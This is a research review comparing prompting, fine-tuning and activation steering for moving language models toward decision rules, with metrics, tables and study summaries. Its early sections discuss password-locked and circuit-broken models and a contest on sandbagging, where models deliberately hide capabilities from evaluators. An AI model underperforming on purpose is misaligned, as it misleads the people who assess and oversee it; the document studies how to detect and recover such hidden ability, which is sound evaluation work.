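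The failure of every technique tried does not prove that a target is out of reach. Le and colleagues locked models with *circuit breaking*, which is further training that changes a model's internal activations, in this case whenever the password is missing. On these models, recovery was −11% with their steering method, at most 19% with fine-tuning and at most 2% with a soft prompt (trained vectors in place of words). The password still brought accuracy close to its original level, and since the password is a short piece of text, a successful prompt existed all along.

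Apparent success can also be misleading. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

### The same techniques in a different order

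*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompting beat fine-tuning on one type of lock but usually lost to it on the other. The experiments used locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, both before post-training ("base") and after it ("instruct"). The method in the last row of the table below combines elements of fine-tuning and steering. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small adjustments to the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The figures are accuracies in percent, so they are not comparable with the recovery rates above.

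| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| LoRA | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Adjustments to selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Anyone who tried only fine-tuning on the password-locked models would have badly underestimated them. The low scores probably don't reflect a limit of fine-tuning, because Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, and probably here too. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

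With so little data, the result also depends heavily on luck. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B was told to underperform and then fine-tuned on four correct demonstrations. Over five runs, its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Since no run can score above 100%, at least one must have scored about 40% or less. An evaluator who did only that run would have underestimated the model. The effect of prompting also varied between models. Five examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

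### Scoring against a ceiling

If no method can get a model above 80% agreement with a rule, then 75% is nearly as good as possible. The normalised gain hides this because it treats 100% as attainable. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, instead compared each result with an estimated ceiling. They worked with reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They trained the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, such as harder programming problems. The ceiling T is the accuracy of the best available method when it can train on up to 650 examples of the target kind. Z is the accuracy before training, and S is the accuracy after training on the original kind only. Their two measures are

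elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

Suppose agreement with an apartment rule starts at 60%, steering raises it to 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. Elicitation is 75/80 = 0.94, most of which comes from the baseline. Differential elicitation removes the baseline and gives 15/80 = 0.19, but even reaching the ceiling would give only 20/80 = 0.25. It is easier to interpret if the ceiling replaces 100% in the normalised gain:

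ceiling-normalised gain = (S − Z) / (T − Z) = 15/20 = 0.75

The ordinary normalised gain is 15/40 = 0.375. Steering covered three-quarters of the distance that any known method can cover, but less than half of the distance to the rule.

On the 15 hardest tests in GENIES, the best method had an average differential elicitation of 12%, and LoRA had 4%. Matching the ceiling would have given 48%, so the best method reached about a quarter of that and LoRA about a twelfth. If the ceiling is a fair estimate of what the models could do, most of the shortfall was not due to a lack of ability.

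Fine-tuning usually set the ceiling in GENIES, where LoRA was the best method for 81% of the targets. This is acceptable there because the LoRA models being compared had never trained on examples of the target kind. It would not work in a comparison where prompting, steering and fine-tuning all use the same examples of one apartment rule. Wherever fine-tuning set the ceiling, it would score exactly 1, even if it had reached only 65% agreement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also puts full fine-tuning at the top of its scale. That is reasonable for finding out how few parameters one can train, but it would favor fine-tuning in a comparison between techniques.

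A ceiling set by fine-tuning can also be too low. On the password-locked Mistral base model, the prompt reached 58% and LoRA 39%, so a ceiling based on LoRA would give the prompt a score above 1. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by using the best result from any technique as the ceiling, but then every new method that beats that result lowers all earlier scores.

A ceiling is better if it doesn't come from one of the techniques being compared. For a password-locked model, that ceiling is its accuracy with the password. For a rule based on a weighted sum, the obvious ceiling is full agreement, since a spreadsheet can achieve it. An evaluator could report the ordinary normalised gain alongside the best agreement that any technique has reached.

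### When training adds something new

Fine-tuning can also produce the opposite error, by giving the model an ability it didn't have. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a contest about *sandbagging*, when a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password, and another team had to identify those two. Prompting helped little, partly because different prompts improved one of the two less than they improved some of the honest models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out the full hidden ability in both.

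Training also raised scores by more than the lock had hidden. One of the two models, Oak, gained about 35 percentage points on a set of computer security puzzles, but giving it the password added only 13, so the lock can't explain the other 22 or so. An honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Several models learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to copy the moves in the demonstration. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which tends to exaggerate gains. An evaluator who took each improvement as a measure of what the model could already do would overestimate its ability in all of these cases.

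Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their ceiling has the same weakness. Training on the target can teach a model new facts and skills, and they found evidence that such training created new internal mechanisms for some simple algorithmic tasks.

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to tell the two cases apart with excess description length, which measures how many bits of useful information a model absorbs in training. If the ability is already there, the first examples do most of the work, and the average number of bits absorbed per example falls as the training set grows. If the model has to learn something new, the average can rise at first, because early examples are of little use until the model has seen enough of the others. (Learning the answer format can distort the start of this curve, so they advise scoring only the answer itself.)

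*Bits That Count* also reports an experiment that supports this interpretation. After models were taught a prerequisite skill, such as multiplication, a task that had required teaching looked more like one where the ability was already present, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Whether an ability has to be taught or only brought out therefore depends on what the model has already learned. The paper reports both patterns in several model families and on tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension.

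### Does teaching count as alignability?

There is a good case for counting agreement that comes from teaching the model a new rule. The definition of alignability limits how much data or how many bits an intervention may use, but not where the agreement comes from. People affected by a model's choices don't care whether it learned the rule last week or during pre-training. Teaching a new rule usually takes more data or bits than eliciting one the model already knows, so the limit already accounts for the difference. Excluding teaching would also require a sharp boundary between the two, which the multiplication experiment suggests is hard to draw.

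The argument against measuring alignability at a large training budget is that almost any large model could learn almost any simple rule with enough training. The result would then mostly measure the training procedure, and differences between models would disappear. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude the French dictionary from reasonable prompts for a similar reason, and a large training set can play the same role as the dictionary. It would also be odd to call two models equally alignable just because both end up at 95%, if one follows the rule after a single example and the other needs 10,000.

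The first view fits the definition better, but the second explains why a score at one large budget isn't enough. Reporting agreement at several budgets would distinguish a model that needs one example from a model that needs 10,000, without requiring anyone to decide which was "really" learning.

An arbitrary decision rule always includes information the model doesn't have. If an evaluator draws weights of −37 for rent and 81 for commute, every technique has to supply those numbers. But the model may already be able to compare apartments and combine several weighted differences. An evaluator could test this by fine-tuning a model on one set of weights and then counting how many examples it takes to teach the model a second, unrelated set. If the second set takes far fewer examples than the first, the first round probably taught the model how to apply weights in general. The original model's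 poor performance would then have been due at least partly to a missing skill rather than to resistance to those particular weights.

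## How far have models been moved toward explicit decision rules?

Most attempts to steer language models target a style or a personality. A few researchers have instead targeted a decision rule and compared the model's choices with it. Some of these rules are ones people might hold, such as treating the better-behaved patient first, while others assign random weights to five attributes.

### Prompting a model to triage patients

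Hu and colleagues published 62 medical triage scenarios in 2024, which often have no right answer. Each scenario tests one of six attributes of a decision-maker: fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism, *continuing care*, *moral desert* and *protocol focus*. Continuing care means staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones. Moral desert means favouring patients who have behaved well, such as someone injured while helping others. Protocol focus means following the rules even when an exception seems sensible. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on the attribute being tested.

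Each target is the high or low side of one attribute, such as fairness. The prompt defines the attribute and describes how someone on that side behaves, and the model is correct if it picks an answer with the matching label. This decision rule is easy to apply because each scenario tests a single attribute and the model seldom has to trade one attribute off against another.

Hu and colleagues average accuracy within each attribute and then across the six attributes. Protocol focus has only three scenarios and utilitarianism has 21, so one changed answer moves the overall score by 5.6 percentage points for protocol focus and 0.8 for utilitarianism.

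The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over high and low targets. The baseline is 50%. A model without access to the target gives the same answer whether the target is high or low, so it is right for exactly one of the two.

| Model | No target | Target in the prompt | Target in the prompt, plus voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 69 | 83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50 | 62 | 75 |
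| Llama 2 13B | 50 | 78 | 85 |

The prompt alone gave Llama 2 13B a normalised gain of 0.56, and voting raised it to 0.69. Prompting had no effect on Falcon. Hu and colleagues put the target in the system message, and they speculate that Falcon handles system messages differently from the other models.

### What the voting does

Hu and colleagues use a voting method called *weighted self-consistency*. They ask the model each question five times with the target in the prompt and five times with the opposite target, at a temperature that lets the answers vary. An answer gains a vote each time the model gives it under the target and loses one each time it appears under the opposite target.

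Suppose a model strongly prefers answer A. With "high fairness" in the prompt, it answers A three times and B twice, and with "low fairness", it answers A five times. A's total is 3 − 5 = −2 and B's is 2 − 0 = 2, so the method picks B, the answer that the target made *more likely*, even though the model mostly answered A under both prompts. This removes the model's default preference, much as subtracting activations does when a researcher builds a steering vector.

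If there are two possible answers, switching the target reverses the sign of every vote, so the method usually gets both targets right or both wrong. This probably explains why voting removed the gap between high and low targets. With the prompt alone, Llama 2 7B scored 69% on high targets and 55% on low ones, but with voting it scored 75% on both.

Voting uses ten answers for each decision, so it takes more computation than a single answer. Its scores also reflect both the model and the vote counting, and someone who typed the same prompt into a chatbot would get the lower single-answer performance.

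### Newer models on the same scenarios

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer models on the triage scenarios, using each model's most likely answer without voting. A later version of Mistral 7B rose from 50% to 75.0%, Llama 3.1 8B to 65.7% and Qwen2.5 32B to 75.3%. Llama 3.3 70B, which has about ten times as many parameters as Mistral, rose from 48.6% to 74.1%.

The attribute mattered at least as much as the model's size. On risk aversion, the prompt had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy but brought Qwen2.5 32B's to 87.5%. On fairness, Llama 3.3 70B reached 83.3% and Llama 3.1 8B only 58.3%. These figures are rough because risk aversion has only eight scenarios and fairness only six.

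The highest overall score, 82.6%, came from a version of Kaleido, a specialised model other researchers built to judge how values apply to a situation. It rates how relevant the target attribute is to each answer and whether the answer supports that attribute. Since Kaleido matched the labels that often, unclear labels can't fully explain why the general models reached only about 75%.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prompted the models to answer opinion surveys as someone from a given region, education level or income group would. This raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 points. A prompt that names a group doesn't state the rule, so a model can fail simply because it hasn't learned how the group answers.

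### The customer in the middle

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, used the same kind of voting to choose insurance plans. They invented three customers: Alex, who avoids risk (a tolerance of 0), Brie, who is moderate (0.5), and Chad, who accepts risk (1.0). In each of 1,000 test cases, each model chose one of four plans for each customer. GPT-5 picked the correct plan 89.5% of the time. GPT-4 and a conventional program trained on 5,000 example cases both scored 89.2%.

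Mainali and colleagues did not run the models without a target, so the baseline is unknown. But if the three customers always need different plans, a model that ignored the customer could be right at most a third of the time. GPT-5's normalised gain would then be at least 0.84.

Both language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but did worse for Brie. GPT-5 must have scored at least 68.5% for Brie, which would be its score if it made no mistakes on the other two, and probably didn't score much higher. Mainali and colleagues suspect the models did worse for Brie because it is hard to describe a moderate attitude to risk without reusing words from the descriptions of the extremes.

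The labels may also be part of the reason. The researchers had trained a neural network on choices at four levels of risk tolerance (0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1.0), then used it to estimate the level each plan implied. Brie's 0.5 lies almost midway between the second and third levels, so a small error in the estimates could change which plan counts as correct. The conventional program did better on Brie, perhaps because it had learned from labelled examples, which the language models did not have.

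Brie is more relevant to arbitrary rules than the other two customers. A model can serve Alex by always picking the safest plan, but most weighted sums require a compromise between attributes. None of these three studies prompted a model with numerical weights for several attributes, so they don't show how well a model would follow the odd apartment rule if the prompt stated it.

### Training on random weights

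The closest test of arbitrary rules is a fine-tuning experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They gave each of 100 characters five random target weights, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for three epochs on 5,000 choices, 50 per character. The recovered weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

A correlation between weights is hard to compare with a share of correct choices, but geometry gives a rough conversion. Two weighted-sum rules disagree on a pair of options only if the pair falls between the planes that divide A from B under each rule. If the differences between options point in all directions equally often, the share of such pairs is the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180°. The random weights average about zero, so the correlation r is close to the cosine of that angle, and

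agreement ≈ 1 − arccos(r) / 180°

This gives about 82% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4o-mini. From a 50% baseline, the normalised gains are about 0.63 and 0.67. The true figures may be higher, because weights estimated from 50 choices contain some error, which lowers the correlation even if the model follows the rule perfectly.

The correlation also doesn't measure how firmly a model applies the right trade-offs, because Plunkett and colleagues standardised the weights. A general bias toward the letter A wouldn't affect it either. Because they pooled all 500 weights, a correlation of 0.84 could mean that the model learned every character's rule fairly well, or that it learned most of them very well and a few badly.

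### The same experiment on open models

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters on 100 characters whose decision rules again had random weights. Every model eventually reached a correlation of about 0.9, so after enough training, size made little difference to how closely a model could follow these rules.

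They calculated the correlation separately for each character's five weights and then averaged, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights of many characters. The averaged correlation misses errors that shift all of a character's weights by the same amount, which pooling would catch. For example, if the target weights are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 and the model learns 40, 20, 0, −20 and −40, the correlation is a perfect 1. But the model ignores one attribute and has the wrong sign on two others, and by the same geometry it would agree with the target on only about 64% of pairs.

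The amount of training also differs. In a separately tuned run, the largest Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.82 at checkpoint 1,000 and 0.92 at checkpoint 3,000. If the checkpoints count training steps, each with 32 choices, the model had trained on about 320 choices per character by checkpoint 1,000 and 960 by checkpoint 3,000. GPT-4o did slightly better than 0.82 with only 50 choices per character. That doesn't show that GPT-4o learns such rules faster, because Atkinson and colleagues used different training settings, and their learning rate was probably still rising at step 1,000.

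They also came close to testing whether a model that has learned some rules can easily learn another. Starting from the model already trained on 100 characters, they trained a smaller adapter on one new character for 24 steps. They kept 32 pairs of these adapters, all with correlations of at least 0.9. But they did not train the same small adapters on the original Qwen3, so it is unclear how much the first 100 rules helped.

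### When the rule appears only in the choices

Both teams also asked their trained models, in a new conversation, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The untrained versions' reports barely correlated with the trained models' fitted weights, so the trained models weren't just guessing from common sense.

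The Qwen3 results were less uniform. At checkpoint 1,000, the correlation between the 32-billion-parameter model's reports and its choices was only 0.25, although the model already followed the rules well. By checkpoint 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.83. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended with negative correlations, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain. In a similar experiment on Google's Gemma 4, only some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced both accurate choices and accurate reports.

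These models seem to have moved about equally far if judged only by their choices, but they differ greatly in how well they explain their recommendations by the rule they follow. Atkinson and colleagues trained the largest Qwen3 to answer immediately, and by the end of training it followed the rules about as well when they let it reason first.

### Setting a price on risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a model toward a particular trade-off and also controlled how firmly it applied that trade-off. Their model chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The target rule prefers the portfolio with the higher value of

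V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where β is the chooser's aversion to risk. The log odds of choosing A are κ(V for A − V for B), so κ plays the same role as the overall scale of the attribute weights. They estimated β at 0.009 for the original Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned one copy toward 0.0045 and another toward 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk. The main part of the training pushed the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" toward the value given by the target rule.

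On portfolios the models had not seen in training, the estimates were close to the targets. The last column applies them to one choice, between a portfolio with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation and another with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Estimated κ | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.039 | 48% |
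| Trained toward 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.72 | 79% |
| Trained toward 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 | 99.7% |

The original model slightly prefers the safer portfolio but chooses almost at random. Training changed its trade-off and made it apply the new one much more consistently.

By Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, the estimates are 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from their targets. Both targets are therefore outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that they are inside. The misses hardly matter in practice, because training removed more than 98% of the original distance to each target.

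This precision is impressive, but the task was easier than learning five random weights because there was only one trade-off to set and each training example supplied the exact log odds, which contain far more information than a single letter. Both targets also kept the usual preferences for higher returns and lower risk. Training a model to prefer low returns would be a better test of whether it can learn an arbitrary rule.

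Two tests measured side effects within the same task. The first tested whether a model treats two identical portfolios alike. On an index where 1 is perfect, the original model scored 0.84 and both trained copies scored about 0.99. The second tested whether adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changes the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other, which it shouldn't. Here the original scored 0.92 and the nearly risk-neutral copy 0.95, but the other copy scored 0.80, so it had become more sensitive to an irrelevant option.

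*Utility Engineering* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, which visibly reduced the model's political bias. The model already agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training, so it had only about half as much room to improve as it would with a random rule, where agreement starts at around 50%.

### Steering a model's appetite for gambling

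The main evidence on activation steering is Zhu and colleagues' experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To build their best steering vector, they showed the model two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100, and asked it to choose one. They kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times.

This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods that explore a probability distribution through a long series of random steps. A gamble that the model likes tends to survive several rounds, so the surviving gambles cluster around its favourites. Suppose each gamble x has an attractiveness π(x), and the model picks a new gamble over the current one with probability

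π(new) / [π(current) + π(new)]

In the long run, each gamble appears among the survivors in proportion to its attractiveness. Next, Zhu and colleagues prompted the model with a question about each gamble's attractiveness and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression to predict attractiveness from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering vector.

They tested the vector on four classic choices. One was between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and another was between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. The other two replaced the gains with losses. Their measure was

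steerability = average of [P(risky option) with the vector added − P(risky option) with it subtracted]

Adding the vector made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues plot the changes in probability but don't state their sizes. The measure has no target value, so it shows how far the choices moved but not whether they reached a particular attitude to risk.

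Zhu and colleagues used the same four gambles to choose the most effective layer for steering and to measure the effect, which probably exaggerates its size. That layer was also close to the model's output, where a vector can easily make the model favour an answer letter without changing how it weighs the options. They randomised the order of the gambles when building the vector but don't describe doing so in the final test. Their example prompt lists the risky option as A, so some of the apparent appetite for risk could be a preference for the letter "A".

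They also asked the model to rate 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping or cheating on an exam, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). Vectors built in the same way changed these ratings, even though the ratings don't involve the letters A and B. The best layer was 8 for ratings and 39 for choices, and each layer has its own vector. These results show that the method transfers to a new task, but not that one intervention changes both behaviours.

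The vector had a visible but modest effect on free text. The model called stealing a cable TV connection "not ethical" when the vector was subtracted, and "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts when it was added.

A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, chose the risky option with 100% probability in all four cases, and none of the vectors changed this. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, which explains why steering couldn't raise the probability but not why it failed to lower it. Perhaps steering changed the logits without noticeably changing the probability. Steering did change the same model's risk ratings.

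### Are fitted weights a reliable yardstick?

The results for random rules depend on weights fitted to a model's choices. These weights would be a poor measure if they changed with the question's wording or the type of regression. Freedman and Toni examined this in unmodified models, using choices between drugs, public policies and software.

Their fitted weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally. Using a simple weighted sum does not seem to limit accuracy, because a regression that let large differences count disproportionately reached only 80.5%, and one with a separate estimate for every combination of differences reached 80.6%.

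Much of the remaining error seems to come from the models' inconsistency. Freedman and Toni posed each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and the labels of the options, and sampled three answers to each version. Two answers to the same problem agreed 73% of the time on average. If all problems were equally noisy, a model would give its more common answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. Any rule based only on the options' attributes could therefore predict at most about 84% of individual answers, and the fitted weights come close to that.

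A model this inconsistent also can't agree with any fixed target rule much more than 84% of the time, however well chosen the rule is. Training may raise this limit, as it did when Buchanan and Foster's models began to apply their trade-offs more consistently.

The fitted weights also predict how the model's choices change when the options change. In 314 test cases, the attribute with the largest fitted influence differed from the one the model named as most important. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted influence from the description changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model named.

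The fitted weights predict some models' choices better than others, from 65% for the reasoning version of Ministral 3 14B choosing software to 89% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies. A low correlation with a target could therefore mean that a model learned the wrong weights or that no set of weights describes its choices well. Reporting how well the fitted weights predict new choices would help tell these apart.

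Buchanan and Foster also found that, in all twelve models they tested as released, adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference was more stable than its strength. This suggests that the trade-offs between attributes are a more reliable measure than the overall scale of the weights, and that a rule fitted to pairs of options may be less accurate for longer lists.

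### Which results can be compared?

| Study | Target | Technique | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | High or low value of one of six triage attributes | Prompting with voting | Share of correct choices | Llama 2 13B: 50% to 85% |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Same | Prompting, one answer | Same | Four models: about 50% to between 66% and 75% |
| Mainali and colleagues | Three levels of risk tolerance | Prompting with voting | Share of correct choices | GPT-5: 89.5%, baseline unknown |
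| Plunkett and colleagues | 100 sets of five random weights | Fine-tuning | Correlation with target weights, pooled | 0.84 and 0.87 |
| Atkinson and colleagues | 100 sets of five random weights | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Correlation with target weights, averaged over characters | About 0.9 for all sizes of Qwen3 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Risk aversion of 0.0045 or 0.0001 | Fine-tuning | Estimated risk aversion | 0.009 to 0.00456 or 0.000087 |
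| Zhu and colleagues | More or less risk-taking | Activation steering | Change in probability of the risky option | Gemma-2-9B moved both ways, Gemma-2-2B hardly at all |

The two triage studies are comparable if voting is left out. With the target in the prompt and no voting, Mistral 7B scored 69% in the first study and a later version scored 75% in the second. This is weak evidence of progress because there were only 62 scenarios and the decoding settings differed.

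The two studies of random weights used the same kind of rule, but different amounts of training data and different ways of averaging the correlation. The higher figure for Qwen3 therefore doesn't show that Qwen3 is easier to move than GPT-4o.

The studies of insurance plans, portfolios and gambles all concern risk, but their measures have no common unit. Only the fine-tuning studies used random rules. No two rows of the table differ only in technique, so these results can't show which of prompting, fine-tuning or steering would bring a given model closest to a given rule.

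## Which technique moves a model furthest when all have the same target?

Ostermann and colleagues point out that researchers seldom make the most direct comparison, which is to give prompting, fine-tuning and steering the same target on the same model. Most comparisons test steering methods against one another or against prompts, and rarely against fine-tuning. A few recent benchmarks test several techniques side by side, but their targets are topics, emotions and writing styles, not decision rules. Prompting usually works best. The size of its lead, and which technique comes second, depend on how precise the target is, how much training data the other techniques get and whether side effects count.

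### Bringing a topic into every answer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make two small Google chatbots, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. The trained methods learned each concept from 72 answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to contain it and 72 of the chatbot's own normal answers for contrast. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the request.

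A judge model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge gets 0, and so does an answer that repeats "bridge" until it stops making sense. An answer that scores 2 for concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for relevance gets 1.5.

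The table averages the scores over two sets of 500 concepts for each model, except that full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts per set.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean (average difference between activations) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
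| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained without labels to break activations into many features, each of which gives a possible steering direction. DiffMean is essentially the averaged vector a researcher would build from contrasting apartment choices.

Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while most of the trained methods scored about the same or slightly lower. On the smaller model, prompting had no meaningful lead over LoReFT.

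Whether fine-tuning or steering comes second depends on how one classifies LoReFT. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but it changes the model's activations, not its parameters, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a steering method. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The choice of method within a technique also mattered more than the choice between techniques, since LoReFT scored about three times as high as DiffMean.

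### Emotions and personality traits

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, tried to make four open models express emotions such as anger, joy and guilt. In one kind of test, the model wrote freely, for example by continuing a story about a late-night text message from an unknown number, and a judge model decided which emotion the writing expressed. In another, the model answered a multiple-choice question about how it felt. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

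| Intervention | Free text with the target emotion | Correct self-report | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction and five example statements | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Strong steering at all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

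Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the target emotion. Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

Strong steering at all layers produced the target emotion most often, but the text was barely coherent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such cases as failures and require a fluency score of at least 4. With that requirement, the prompt with examples ranks first.

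They ran each experiment with three random seeds and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. On free text, the prompt with examples beat both steering at the middle layers (p = 0.006) and supervised fine-tuning (p = 0.0015). They did not test steering against fine-tuning. The gap between those two is 1.1 points, smaller than fine-tuning's standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so they are best treated as tied.

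The seeds changed which examples went into the prompt and how training began, so a low p-value means that the gap would probably appear again in a rerun, but it gives little evidence about whether the gap would hold for other emotions, models or prompts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also chose the rows in their table from a study with more than 15,000 configurations, and the tests don't correct for that selection.

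The self-report scores overstate prompting's advantage. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a human experiencing anger, so the model can find the answer to "how do you feel?" in its instructions. For fine-tuning, the researchers removed such instructions from the training texts, so the model had to infer the emotion from how people wrote.

Prompting also came first on free text for the other three models, but the technique in second place changed. The table gives each technique's highest accuracy among the reported interventions with a fluency score of at least 3.5. A different judge model scored these experiments and gave lower marks for text quality.

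| Model | Prompting | Steering | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.5% | 74.6% | 62.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 93.9% | 53.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 49.8% | 84.6% |

Steering might have done somewhat better at strengths between those reported. On Qwen3-4B, doubling the strength at the middle layers raised accuracy from 32.8% to 71.9% but lowered fluency from 4.3 to 2.7.

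Steering worked best on personality traits. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured extraversion with a questionnaire, questions about everyday situations, and essays. Steering at a few middle layters matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and essays. Fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but poorly on the other two, so the multiple-choice questionnaire alone would have made it look much more effective. The essay results deserve little weight because the classifier that scored them was only 61% accurate on human-written essays. Prompting was still the strongest technique overall across the five traits they tested.

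### Vague and precise targets

The targets in AxBench and the emotion study happen to vary in precision, while *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies it deliberately. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 targets at three levels of detail. At the coarsest level, a target might be to express autonomy. The next level specifies how, such as by describing self-directed choices. The finest level requires particular wording, such as the phrase "self-authored".

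The tests used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model scored answers from 0 to 4 on concept, relevance and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these three scores, averaged over the models and over targets for personality, sentiment and language. RePS is a steering vector trained to make answers that match the target more likely than answers that don't.

| Level of the target | No intervention | Instruction | Prompt with three example pairs | DiffMean | RePS |
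|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | 0.99 | 2.85 | 3.14 | 2.79 | 2.89 |
| How to express it | 1.02 | 3.06 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 2.75 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 2.98 | 3.20 | 0.13 | 1.31 |

At the coarsest level, steering does about as well as a plain instruction. At the finest level, DiffMean has almost no effect and RePS scores less than half as high as a plain instruction. Making the vectors stronger didn't fix this. Xu and colleagues found that the required words were often still missing even when the text had deteriorated. An instruction can include the exact phrase, whereas a vector is derived from 70 pairs of example answers that also contain many other words.

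Steering does better on the concept score alone. At the coarsest level, RePS averages 2.97 for concept, compared with 2.82 for the prompt with examples and 2.57 for the plain instruction. The trained vector moved the models furthest toward the target but lost its lead overall because its answers were less relevant or less fluent.

This probably means that steering works less well for exact decision rules. "Prefer cheap apartments" resembles the coarse targets. "Pay up to $12.50 more a month for each extra square metre" is much more specific, although it concerns a trade-off rather than a choice of words. SteerEval didn't test numerical trade-offs. It also didn't include fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would work better for precise targets.

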